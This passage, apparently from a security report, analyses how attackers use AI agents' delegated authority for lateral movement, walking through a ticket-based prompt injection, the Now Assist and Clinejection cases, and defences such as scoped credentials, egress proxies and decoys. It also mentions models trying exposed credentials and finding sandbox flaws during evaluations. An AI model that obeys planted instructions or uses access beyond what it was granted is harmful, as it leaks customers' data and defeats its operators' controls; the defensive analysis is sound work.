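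Good practice still helps, as the NCSC says, but the company has to apply it far more thoroughly against an agent. By the same arithmetic, removing nine out of ten of those passwords lowers the agent's chance to 33%. That is a large improvement, but it is still higher than the human's chance before the cleanup. To bring the agent's chance down to 10%, the company would have to remove about 97% of the passwords.

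An agent that searches exhaustively, opening 2,000 files for example, also gives defenders many chances to notice it. The NCSC says current frameworks are easy to detect, though later ones may be harder to detect. Detection helps only if someone acts on it in time. At the rate in Unit 42's 140-minute case, an agent runs about 340 commands in the hour after an alert. If the alert comes on Friday evening and nobody reads it until Monday morning, the agent has around 60 hours to keep working.

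Companies could let their own agents respond at the same speed, but a defensive agent that wrongly disconnects the customer database causes an outage itself, whereas an attacker's agent that tries the wrong password can try another. The NCSC's Dave Chismon considers autonomous defence too immature to rely on and expects AI to favour attackers in the short term. Unit 42 said in August that the balance of power had already shifted to attackers, as Kapko reports in *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power* (2026). Unit 42's parent company sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

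There is only early evidence on the number of attacks. On November 3, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws that AI was uncovering, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, without giving a count. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some had caused downtime and others had left a foothold for agents or people to use later. A company that finds such a foothold can't assume that the intruder has finished with it, even if the network has been quiet for weeks.

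## Lateral movement through an agent's delegated authority

The intruder at Hugging Face had to run code on a worker and use stolen credentials to move between systems. An attacker needs neither if an AI agent already has access to both systems. If the attacker can write to one system, they can plant text there that causes the agent to act in the other when it reads it.

Suppose someone opens an ordinary customer account with the company. They can file tickets and read the replies, but they can't connect to the customer database. An attack could go like this:

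1. The attacker files a ticket whose text asks for another customer's records.
2. The support agent opens the ticket, and the model treats the text as part of its task.
3. The model requests a database lookup, and the harness sends it with the agent's own access token.
4. The database server finds the token valid and returns the records.
5. The agent writes its answer in the ticket, where the attacker reads it.

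The attacker has taken data from a system they never connected to, without running code on the company's machines or holding any of its credentials. They used the agent's delegated authority, the permissions it exercises on behalf of a user or, in this case, the company. The attack works only if the agent is allowed to look up any account, not just the ticket author's.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone tricks into using its authority for them. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy's 1988 article about an incident at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. A compiler there kept usage statistics in a protected directory, so the operators let it write to files in that directory. It also wrote debugging output to any file the user named. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler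 overwrote it.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines a confused deputy by four conditions, which fit both the compiler and the support agent.

| Condition | Compiler | Support agent |
|---|---|---|
| The user lacks a privilege | The user may not write to the billing file | The attacker may not read other customers' records |
| The deputy has it | The compiler may write to files in its own directory | The agent's token opens every account |
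| The user sends the deputy a request | The user runs the compiler and names an output file | The attacker files a ticket |
| The deputy uses the privilege as a result | The compiler overwrites the billing file | The agent looks up the records |

A confused deputy attack requires all of these conditions, so the company could prevent it by giving the agent a narrower token, keeping strangers' text away from it, or checking on whose behalf it makes each call.

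The third condition is the hardest to apply to agents. The compiler's user ran it directly, but an employee may start an agent that later reads an attacker's text. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses a narrower definition, in which the agent has access that the authenticated user who started the task lacks, as when an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries. Under this definition, an agent that an administrator starts isn't a confused deputy if the administrator could have done the same things, even if planted text determined the action. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) covers that case too, because its test is whether someone has used injected content to direct an agent's legitimate authority toward an attacker's goal.

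The compiler Hardy described had authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. Hardy found no faulty line of code. He proposed capabilities, which are references that identify a file and carry the permission to use it. The user would then have had to supply a capability for the billing file, and they didn't have one.

The equivalent for the support agent would be a permission that comes with each ticket and covers only the account of the person who wrote it. The harness has to attach that permission itself, because planted text can influence anything the model chooses. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends separately considering, before each tool call, who passed authority to whom and where the content that prompted the call came from. In the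 attack above, the company had given the agent access to the database, but the request for the records came from a stranger's ticket.

### Why the network log looks normal

A firewall allows or blocks connections mainly by their source, destination and type. The company has to allow every connection this attack uses, because the support agent needs the same connections to handle legitimate tickets.

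| Event | What the attacker gains | What the network log contains |
|---|---|---|
| The ticket arrives | Text in the ticket system | A web connection to the public form |
| The agent reads it | Influence over the model | The agent connects to the ticket server and the router |
| The agent queries the database | Another customer's records leave the database | The agent connects to the database server |
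| The agent replies | The records appear in the attacker's ticket | The agent connects to the ticket server |

The ticket about the double charge would produce the same entries, plus a connection to the billing agent. Here the usual program connects from the usual address, whereas an intruder with a stolen database password might be detected logging in from an unfamiliar machine. TLS also hides the account number in the query from a firewall that doesn't decrypt traffic. The response might be noticeably large if the attacker requested thousands of records, but not if they requested one.

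The evidence is in the applications' logs. The ticket system records who wrote the ticket, and the database server can record which account the agent looked up. Neither log is suspicious on its own, but comparing them reveals the mismatch between the author and the account.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* audited the public code of three agent toolkits: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's payments toolkit. All three restrict which tools an agent can use, but none checks by default whether a particular call is permitted with the values the model has chosen. In a test with simulated payments, LangChain's default code carried out a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. Adding a check against a list of approved accounts blocked the same call.

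Models differ in how often they request such a call. The same paper summarises tests of 27 models in which planted text presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the task. The 12 cheaper models, which a company might choose for high volumes of tickets, attempted the action 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for the 15 flagship models. Rates ranged from 0% for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for GPT-4o mini. The tests ran in a sandbox, so they don't show how often attacks would succeed against a protected system. But an attacker can file several tickets, and if a model complied 19% of the time and each attempt were independent, there would be a 65% chance that it complied at least once in five tickets.

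### Now Assist

AppOmni, which sells security for business software, demonstrated this kind of attack in Now Assist, the AI system on ServiceNow's platform for managing workplace requests. Now Assist lets an agent that can't finish a task alone find other agents to help. By default, agents deployed to the same chat channel join one team and can discover one another, often without administrators realising it.

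Aaron Costello, who led the research, used two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents, one that reads and categorises tickets and another that can also create and change records. Costello created a user who could file tickets but not read other people's, and planted instructions in that user's ticket. When an administrator asked the first agent to categorise the ticket, it enlisted the second agent, which copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the one containing the instructions. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, the agents gave a malicious user the administrator role and emailed data out of the system.

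The two agents had different tools but the same user permissions, although AppOmni describes the case as a harmless agent recruiting more powerful ones. By default, Now Assist agents run with the privileges of whoever started the conversation, so both had the administrator's privileges. The case therefore meets the four conditions in *Proof-of-Continuity* if planted text counts as a request. It does not meet the narrower definition, because the administrator was entitled to read both tickets.

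According to AppOmni, ServiceNow confirmed that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. Costello largely agreed about the cause. He told The Hacker News (2025) that the behaviour "isn't a bug in the AI" but the expected result of certain default settings. The attack also required tools that could act without a person's approval. AppOmni has a commercial interest in the finding, since it announced on November 19 a product to block such attacks (AppOmni, 2025). Costello's tests show that the attack was possible but provide no evidence that anyone had used it against a ServiceNow customer.

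### Clinejection

In February 2026, a similar weakness preceded a real unauthorised software release. The developers of Cline, an open-source coding assistant, had added an AI agent in December 2025 to sort the bug reports, or issues, that the public files on GitHub. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) showed that instructions in an issue's title could make this agent run code. The agent complied in every attempt on a copy of the repository.

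Cline's *Post-mortem* says the agent's job could read the source code and write to issues, but not change the code. However, it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that built and published Cline's nightly test version. Code running in the agent's job could plant files in the cache that would make the nightly job expose its publishing credentials when it loaded them. An attacker could also use those credentials to publish the production version.

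Adnan Khan reported the flaw on January 1 and got no substantive answer, so he published it on February 9. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong access token for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. On February 17, someone used the token that Cline should have deleted to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, the open-source assistant. Cline took about eight hours to publish a corrected version and revoke the token. The attack did not affect Cline's editor extensions.

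Nobody has established that the person who published this version got in through an issue title. Adnan Khan found signs of cache tampering between January 31 and February 3 and considered the issue-sorting agent the most obvious route, but he couldn't confirm it. *AI agents as attack pivots* (Schneider, 2026) calls it very likely that the attacker followed the demonstrated path.

Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites an estimate by the security company StepSecurity of roughly 4,000 downloads of the compromised release. grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* counts these downloads as machines and treats the issue title as the confirmed cause. grith was about to launch a security product for coding agents. The number of affected developers may be much lower, because one machine can download a package several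 times and automated build systems also download packages. Cline says that it delivered no malicious code, because OpenClaw is a legitimate program. OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, classifies the release as malicious. The two descriptions differ mainly over whether installing a legitimate program without permission is malicious.

Schneider counts six boundaries between the public issue and developers' machines in the demonstrated attack. The attack crossed the first two through the agent's delegated authority, moving from the issue to the agent and then to running code. It crossed the other four using the shared cache and stolen publishing credentials, which are ordinary means of lateral movement.

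### Orca's third dimension

Orca Security, a cloud security vendor, calls the technique "AI-induced lateral movement" and considers it a third dimension of lateral movement, after networks and identities. In its hypothetical example, an intruder has broken into a container but can't reach other machines from there. The intruder's only useful permission is to edit the labels on the company's cloud servers, so they write instructions in a label and wait for a security engineer's AI assistant to read it. The assistant may have access to many systems that the intruder doesn't, and the instructions could let the intruder reach those systems through it.

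Orca tested part of this scenario on Prowler, an open-source cloud security tool with an AI assistant. Text in a server's label made the assistant change its style of speech, list its tools and run a harmless one. Orca also proposed hiding instructions in the comments of an order in Open Mercato, a framework for business software, but called this an attack hypothesis. The Prowler test shows that data from one system can steer an assistant's tool calls, but neither example shows an attacker gaining access to a second system.

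*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), a wider survey, reports more cases but defines lateral movement more broadly, as the spread of an attack to further agents, users, applications or systems. It found lateral movement in none of three cases from 2023, three of 12 from 2024, and eight of 21 from 2025 and January 2026. The rise from 25% to 38% between the last two periods could easily be due to chance in samples this small.

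The sample also consists of prominent cases and mixes laboratory demonstrations with real incidents, so the shares are weak evidence of how often such attacks happen. One of the eight recent cases is a coding agent that exposed a service to the internet, which wouldn't by itself give an attacker access to a second system. The paper gives three different totals (15, 21 and 22) for attacks that passed through at least four of its seven stages.

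### Whether this is lateral movement

The best reason to call the support agent example lateral movement is that the attacker starts with access to the ticket system and ends up with records from the database. A company that separates those two systems does so to prevent this.

MITRE's catalogue already lists lateral movement techniques that resemble the abuse of an agent's delegated authority. In internal spearphishing, an intruder uses a colleague's account to deceive other staff. In session hijacking, an intruder takes over a connection that a legitimate user has already opened, and doesn't need that user's password. Planting text that an agent obeys combines features of both, because the attacker deceives the agent and uses access it already has.

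Schneider distinguishes this from ordinary credential abuse. An intruder who steals identities has to obtain a password or access token and use it somewhere else. An attacker who works through an agent influences how it uses its credentials without ever handling them. Replacing a stolen password stops only the first kind of attacker. Clinejection, Schneider's main example, fits this distinction poorly, since whoever published the unauthorised version did have a stolen token.

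One argument against calling this lateral movement is that MITRE's definition requires the attacker to enter and control a remote system, and here the attacker never enters or controls the database server. They can't explore the database freely, because every further lookup requires the agent to cooperate again. The agent's token is valid for each lookup, so the access rules work as the company set them. On this view, the attacker misuses a privilege, as Tymshare's user did when the compiler overwrote the billing file. That user didn't move to another system, because everything happened on one computer.

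The published cases don't settle the argument, because no attacker in them reached a clearly separate second system using only the agent's authority.

| Case | Second system reached | Stolen credentials | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now Assist | No, only other records on the same platform | None | Demonstration |
| Clinejection | Yes, the release process and the npm registry | Yes | Demonstration, then a real release by an unconfirmed route |
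| Orca's test on Prowler | No | None | Demonstration with a harmless tool |

The term "lateral movement" is most useful when an attacker can act in a system that the company deliberately kept out of their reach. By that test, the attack through the support agent is a limited form of lateral movement, and the Now Assist case is privilege escalation. Calling every obeyed instruction lateral movement would blur this difference and exaggerate how far attackers get.

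### What depends on the answer

The label affects what a security team looks for. A team that expects ordinary lateral movement will search for unfamiliar connections and logins, and find none. If it discovers the attack some other way, it may isolate machines and replace credentials. The support agent would then receive a new token with the same permissions, read the same ticket and repeat the same actions. Brodt and colleagues note that planted text can lie dormant in documents or emails until an application retrieves it, so the team has to find and remove the text, including any copies the agent has made.

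A team that expects misuse of privilege will ask whose permissions the agent used. In the Now Assist attack, it used those of the administrator, who had only asked for a ticket to be categorised. The user who planted the text appears in the records only as the ticket's author.

Schneider recommends logging five things for each agent action: the source of its input and how far the company trusts that source, the tool it called and the values it passed, the result of the access policy check, whether a person approved the action, and what it changed in other systems. An investigator could then trace a lookup back to the ticket that caused it. Schneider also suggests an alert for when an agent departs from its usual behaviour, such as a cloud security agent querying staff records. This would work less well for the support agent, which looks up customers' accounts all day, so a better test there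 is whether the account belongs to the ticket's author.

*DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that tightening an agent's permissions isn't always enough to prevent misuse of its delegated authority. Limits on authority can stop a misled agent from sending data to unapproved destinations or widening its own permissions. But a control that ignores the content and quantity of data can't prevent a leak to a destination that the agent is allowed to use and outsiders can observe, such as a reply to a ticket. If the agent is allowed to read internal notes about a customer and write to that customer, its permissions alone can't keep the notes out of the reply, so something has to inspect the text.

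Responsibility is harder to assign, because each component may have done what its owner intended. Hardy traced the fault to the moment when the operators gave the compiler its extra authority. ServiceNow places much of the responsibility on customers, who have to review their settings even though the risky ones were defaults. If a vendor regards a behaviour as intended, customers can't count on a security fix. Cline, by contrast, accepted responsibility for its configuration, writing that giving a model command-line access while it processed strangers' text was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

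Surapani and colleagues argue that a company should be able to trace every consequential action to a person, show that it stayed within what that person delegated, and let them contest it. They found few documented systems that reliably do all three. If the support agent sends a refund to the wrong customer, records from the payment system and the billing agent can show that the payment system received a valid order from the billing agent, which was acting on the support agent's request. But unless the company also recorded which ticket prompted that request, it can't tell whether a customer deceived the support agent or the agent made a mistake.

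## Segmentation, credentials and egress control

Knowing which ticket prompted a refund helps an investigator after an attack. To limit the attack, a company has to decide beforehand which systems each agent can reach, which credentials it holds and where it can send data.

### Zero trust

Many companies put their strongest defences where their network meets the internet and let the machines inside connect to one another fairly freely. An intruder who gets past the border can then move around with little to stop them. *Zero Trust Architecture*, a NIST publication (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), describes an alternative in which the company assumes that an attacker is already on its network and so trusts a request from inside no more than one from outside.

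An enforcement point then holds each request while a decision point checks who sent it, what state the sending program or device is in, and whether policy allows this access. If the checks pass, the enforcement point opens the connection. Permission for one system doesn't carry over to another.

Everyone in the zone behind an enforcement point has the same level of trust. Rose and colleagues compare this zone to an airport boarding area, where passengers and staff mix after a single security check. They advise making each zone as small as possible by moving the enforcement point close to the system it protects.

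The framework covers programs as well as people, so the support agent can be a requester. But the decision point examines the requester and the request, and a support agent that obeys a planted instruction still has the same identity. Rose and colleagues also limit their principles to work within an organisation or with its partners, because a company can't impose internal policies on anonymous customers. Those customers write the tickets. In the NIST paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) suggest exploring ways to record where an agent's prompts and data came from, so that access policies can take their origin into account. They don't specify how to do this.

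### Counting reachable systems

The effect of each measure is easier to see on a graph in which each system is a point and an arrow runs from A to B if an intruder who controls A can get into B. Unless B itself has a flaw, getting in requires both a network route from A to B and a credential that B accepts. From the starting point, the intruder can reach every system that a chain of arrows leads to.

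Suppose an intruder controls the worker that opens customers' spreadsheets for the support agent. The worker holds a password for the ticket database. The node it runs on has a credential for a secrets store, a service that keeps passwords and keys for other programs. The store holds keys to the build server and to the production cluster, which runs the company's live product. The arrows are:

- worker to ticket database
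- worker to secrets store, through the node credential
- secrets store to build server
- secrets store to production cluster

The intruder can therefore reach four systems. If the company removes the node credential, the intruder can reach only the ticket database. Other changes help less or in a different way.

| Change | Systems the intruder can still reach | Number |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ticket database, secrets store, build server, production cluster | 4 |
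| Delete the production key from the store | Ticket database, secrets store, build server | 3 |
| Block network routes from the worker's node to the build server and production | Ticket database, secrets store | 2 |
| Block the network route from the node to the secrets store | Ticket database | 1 |
| Remove the node credential | Ticket database | 1 |

The count is accurate only if the map is complete. If the build server can publish software to the production cluster, the map needs a fifth arrow, and the intruder can still reach all four systems after the production key is deleted. Blocking the last two routes also has a limit, because the intruder still holds both keys and can use them from any other machine that has a route.

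The last two changes have the same effect by different means, so a company that makes both has a backup if one fails. If mistakes make each change ineffective one time in 20, and the mistakes are independent, both fail one time in 400. The mistakes may not be independent, since one faulty setup script can misconfigure both routes and credentials.

A node usually needs a credential to join its cluster and fetch software, so in practice the company would remove the node's permission to read the secrets store and give the few programs that need secrets their own workload identities.

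### Closing network routes

Segmentation divides a network so that each system can reach only those it needs. Older designs separate large zones, such as offices and data centres. A company with agents can also write rules for each workload (a separate program or group of containers). If 40 agent workers share one zone without further rules, each can open connections to the other 39, which makes 40 × 39 = 1,560 possible connections. If each worker needs to contact only three others, per-workload rules reduce that to 120.

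*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes a hypothetical attack on a support agent much like the one in the running example. An attacker compromises a third-party scheduling component that the agent uses. The agent still relies on permission checks made at startup, so the attacker can use sensitive account functions. Because the company hasn't separated its agents properly, the attacker then moves to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Segmentation would block routes the support agent never needs, but blocking its route to the billing agent would also stop legitimate refunds. The billing agent therefore has to check each order that arrives by that route.

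Egress control restricts the outside destinations a system may contact. An intruder's code often needs an outside connection to receive commands, download tools or send stolen keys to another machine. The safest rule denies every outbound connection by default and makes one exception, for a proxy:

1. A firewall lets the worker connect only to the proxy and to the internal systems it needs.
2. The worker asks the proxy for an outside address.
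3. The proxy compares the address with a list of approved destinations.
4. It forwards approved requests, records them, and refuses the rest or holds them for a person to review.

The UK's NCSC recommended this approach in its interim advice on agents in August 2026. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the agency suggests service-aware proxies where a list of addresses gives too little control. Such a proxy may have to decrypt the traffic, which would let its operator read the conversation, as a model router's operator can.

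The company also has to control DNS lookups. A worker that can look up any domain name can send data out inside the names, even if the firewall blocks every connection that would follow.

Attackers can also get around lists of approved destinations by opening accounts on approved services. The intruder at Hugging Face directed the attack from public online services, and a company that approves such a service for its own work may also allow traffic to the attacker's account. The policy gate in the router tests had the same weakness, and a proxy that checks only domain names would also miss malicious code on an approved site.

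An agent that uses a hosted model must reach at least one outside destination, the model provider. Large cloud companies offer private connections that give the provider's service an address inside the customer's own network. Requests then travel over the cloud company's network, and the worker needs no route to the internet. The provider still reads the conversation. An intruder might also use the approved connection to store stolen data in their own account with the same provider, so the customer should restrict the connection to its own accounts where the provider supports this.

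Turner reports that the NCSC ranks network restrictions on four levels, from unrestricted access to no external network access. The highest level requires a locally hosted model, so a company whose model runs at an outside provider can't reach it even with a private connection.

### Running untrusted code in isolation

The spreadsheet worker opens files from strangers, so the company should plan for one of those files to run malicious code. The company can open each file in a small virtual machine that has no credentials or network connection and is deleted afterwards. Containers share the host's kernel, but a virtual machine has its own, so an intruder who exploits a kernel flaw still has to break out of the virtual machine.

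In the graph, the intruder now starts at a point with no arrows leading out. But the worker still passes the spreadsheet's contents back to the agent, and those contents may include instructions.

The NCSC has a second four-level scale for this kind of isolation, ranging from an agent that runs beside other workloads with no barrier between them to one on dedicated hardware. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the agency also advises separating the place where the agent runs, its supporting infrastructure and the servers that run the model, where possible. If a company hosts its own model, this separation keeps code that escapes from a worker off the machine that serves every other agent.

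The agency also warns that agents may find configuration mistakes or flaws in the sandbox itself, and recommends several layers of isolation with regular checks. Models have found flaws in AISI's own live systems, which supports the warning.

### Limiting credentials

A node can get its credential from a cloud metadata service, which answers requests at a fixed local address. Without protection, any program on the machine that can make a web request can request the credential. Amazon's newer version of the service requires a program to first obtain a session token, using a different type of web request. This stops an attacker who can only make a server fetch an address of their choosing, as a malicious tool server can during MCP login. Code running on the worker can still get the credential because it can make both requests.

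To stop that code, the company can block containers from reaching the metadata address, or limit replies to a single network hop so that they don't reach a container with its own virtual network. Neither measure works once the intruder controls the node, because the node must be able to read its own credential. The damage then depends on how much that credential can access.

Short lifetimes also make a stolen credential less useful. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that credentials expire when the job is complete, and that extra rights granted for a subtask end when the subtask does. For high-impact actions, they recommend separate credentials issued only when needed.

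An automated intruder can do a lot with a credential that lasts an hour. If an agent as fast as the one in Unit 42's 140-minute case steals a one-hour credential at a random moment, it has an average of half an hour to use it, enough for about 170 commands. A five-minute credential leaves time for about 14, though one command may be enough to copy a database.

Limiting what the credential opens therefore matters more than limiting how long it lasts. A token for the ticket about the double charge could open only that customer's payment records. If the database held 50,000 customers, a thief with the token would still get the records of only one, however fast they worked. The same reasoning applies to types of action. Steelwise's *What NCSC said this month*, a consultancy's summary of the agency's advice, gives the example of an agent that needs to send email but shouldn't have permission to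 delete it.

Task-limited credentials are harder to design for agents than for ordinary programs because nobody knows in advance every step an agent will take. Booth and colleagues pose this as an open question. Processing a refund always requires roughly the same records, but a coding agent looking for the cause of a fault may need a file nobody expected, and must then stop or ask for more access.

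A company can also keep credentials outside the agent's process. The agent sends its request without a key, and a proxy checks the destination and the action, then adds the key just before forwarding the request. Turner lists this among the NCSC's suggestions. An intruder who reads the process's memory finds no key, and a key that never enters the conversation can't leak to a model router.

Keeping the key outside the worker prevents the intruder from stealing it, but they can still send requests through the proxy for as long as they control the worker. The proxy therefore needs its own rules, such as a maximum refund. It also holds many keys in one place, as the LiteLLM gateways did, so it needs at least as much protection as the systems those keys unlock.

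### A ticket that still reaches production

Suppose the company has removed the node credential, and the worker can reach only the ticket database. The company also has an operations agent that reads fault tickets and can deploy fixes to the production cluster. This agent runs on a different node, with its own credential and a legitimate network route.

This adds a different kind of arrow to the graph, from the ticket database to the operations agent, because the agent reads text there that an attacker can write. Another arrow leads from the agent to the production cluster. The attacker no longer needs the spreadsheet worker, since any customer can file a ticket.

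Reaching production this way is less reliable than logging in with a stolen key, because the model may ignore the instruction. But firewall rules and credentials on the support agent's side don't affect the path, which makes the operations agent a confused deputy. The company can change this path in three ways.

| Change | Is the path closed? | What the attacker can still do | What the company loses |
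|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower permissions: the agent can read production logs but not deploy | Yes, for changes to production | Try to extract what the logs contain | Automatic fixes |
| Separation: the agent that deploys never sees the ticket's text | Yes, for free-form instructions | Cause a wrong choice from a fixed list | Flexibility with unusual faults |
| Human approval before each deployment | No | Try to get a harmful change past the reviewer | Speed and staff time |

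Narrower permissions are the most dependable safeguard because the cluster blocks a forbidden change whatever the model decides. A partial restriction that lets the agent restart services but not alter them may suit the company better. An attacker couldn't use the agent to install anything, but could still cause a denial of service by restarting services repeatedly.

Separation preserves more of the agent's usefulness. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend dividing duties between roles such as a "Reader" and an "Actuator". For example, a reading agent with no powerful tools can turn each ticket into a short form that names one of 12 services and one of three actions: restart the service, return it to its previous version, or call an engineer. Ordinary software rejects anything else. The operations agent receives only the form, so an attacker who completely controls the reading agent can choose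 among 36 orders but can't write a new one. If someone later adds a comments field, an attacker could again use it to send instructions to the operations agent.

Human approval leaves the path open but requires a person to review changes made through it. If a reviewer catches 90% of harmful changes and an attacker gets ten of them proposed, the chance that at least one gets through is 65%. If the first rejection prompts someone to find the ticket and suspend the agent, the chance falls to 10%, because the attacker succeeds only if the reviewer misses the first change. The joint guidance therefore prioritizes investigating actions that reviewers have refused. It also states that designers or operators, never the agent, must decide which actions need approval.

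For actions with moderate stakes, the guidance suggests approval by several agents. This works less well if they all read the same ticket, because text that misleads one may mislead the others. For the operations agent, using the fixed form and requiring human approval for rollbacks would block free-form instructions while keeping restarts automatic.

### Decoys, logs and alerts

A decoy credential is a password or key that no legitimate program uses. Defenders leave it where an intruder would look, and any attempt to use it triggers an alert. False alarms should be rare, since nobody has a good reason to try it.

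Decoys work especially well against agents that search thoroughly. In the earlier example, one in 500 internal files contained a working password. Suppose the company also puts a decoy password in one file in every 100. A person who reads 50 random files has a 39% chance of finding a decoy, while an agent that reads 2,000 is almost certain to find one. Five of every six passwords in the files are now decoys, so an intruder who tries each password as soon as they find it has about an 83% chance of setting off the alarm before using a real one.

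A careful intruder may recognise a decoy, for example because the account behind it looks unused, or may avoid credentials altogether. The company's own agents can also set off the alarm, which the company would probably want to know about. A coding agent that lacks access to a system might find the decoy and try to use it, as some models did with exposed credentials during security evaluations.

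Liu and colleagues planted cloud keys in their router study and showed that such decoys can reveal real thefts. The study doesn't measure how often decoys detect theft, because a thief may copy a key and never use it.

The attack through the operations agent involves no stolen credential, so decoy keys don't detect it. Logs can reveal it if each entry records the agent, the user it was acting for and the content that prompted the action. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a purchasing agent whose records look legitimate because an attacker acts under its trusted identity. In another example, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

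The guidance therefore recommends that agents have no write access to logs, and that a person review every request to delete a log. Turner reports that the NCSC wants companies to keep the agent's transcripts together with proxy and network records, where possible in a form nobody can alter. An investigator can then compare what the agent wrote with what it sent.

Logs that store every model request in full can become very large. For the earlier hundred-turn task, storing only the new input at each turn would take about a fiftieth of the space. An investigator could still rebuild each request if the log also records when the harness shortened the history. The logs contain customers' data and perhaps passwords, so they also need protection.

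Even if an alert reaches a responder within minutes, as it now should at Hugging Face, the responder still needs time to understand it and act. For a strong signal, such as the use of a decoy credential, the company can automatically cut off the agent or machine involved and investigate afterwards. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend rules that restrict an agent's permissions as soon as it behaves unexpectedly.

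Responding automatically to weaker signals gives attackers another way to deny service, because they could shut an agent down by planting text that makes it behave oddly. Suspending one agent's credential does less harm than disconnecting the customer database, so the company can allow suspension on weaker evidence.

Stopping an agent may take more than ending its process. The NCSC advises companies to be able to cut its network access and its connection to the model as well. Turner reports that the agency also suggests running autonomous agents only during office hours at first, when people are watching, and extending them to nights and weekends once the controls have worked. It also suggests making an agent's outbound traffic identifiable, so that an outsider who sees the agent misbehave knows whom to contact.

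### Evidence, official guidance and cost

The reachability counts describe an invented network, and they show which paths a control cuts but not how often real attackers would have taken them. The joint guidance, which CISA (2026) announced on May 1, contains expert advice but no measurements of how much any recommendation reduces intrusions. The NCSC expects good practice to change as the evidence develops, and its August advice is a stopgap until formal guidance replaces it.

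Some measurements of individual controls exist. The simulated payments test supports checking the details of each action, but it covered only one kind of attack. AISI's Zero Energy network combined many controls, and GPT-6.2 Astra got through them every time, though the conditions favoured the attacker. Preventive controls may therefore only delay the strongest models. If so, much of the controls' value lies in giving defenders time to respond.

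NIST has not yet turned its principles into detailed controls for agents. Its concept paper on agent identity drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NCCoE offers a summary of the comments on the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and is still asking for more. A separate project will adapt NIST's main catalogue of security controls to AI. On October 20, 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* listed planned versions for single agents and for groups of agents, but the only draft it offered was an outline for predictive AI.

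A company that wants to act now has to weigh the drawbacks itself. Zero trust takes considerable work. NIST worked with 24 collaborators to build 19 example systems from commercial products, and Rose and colleagues expect most organisations to run a mixture of old and new designs while they convert one use at a time. Zero trust also checks every request centrally, so if the decision point fails or an attacker floods it, agents lose access to everything behind it. Rose and colleagues list denial of service among the threats to zero trust systems.

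The loss of usefulness depends on the agent. The support agent contacts the same few services all day, so a short list of approved destinations barely reduces its usefulness. A research agent that visits 70 to 140 domains for each query can't work from such a list. The company could give it open access to the web and remove its access to internal systems, which limits lateral movement without limiting the research.

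Approvals take up too much staff time if the company requires them for every tool call. With 437 ordinary tickets a day and three tool calls per ticket, a person who spends 30 seconds on each call would need almost 11 hours. If only refunds need approval and one ticket in ten leads to a refund, reviewing them at two minutes each takes about an hour and a half. The reviewer will probably also check each request more carefully when there are fewer of them.

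Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, thinks the NCSC's best advice is to decide how much autonomy an agent needs before choosing any technical control. The joint guidance is stricter and says organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should consider simpler ways to handle repetitive work, including dropping tasks of little value. Read literally, this would rule out a support agent that sees payment records and starts refunds. The company could keep the agent for sorting tickets and drafting replies, and have ordinary software compare the payment records and refund duplicate charges.
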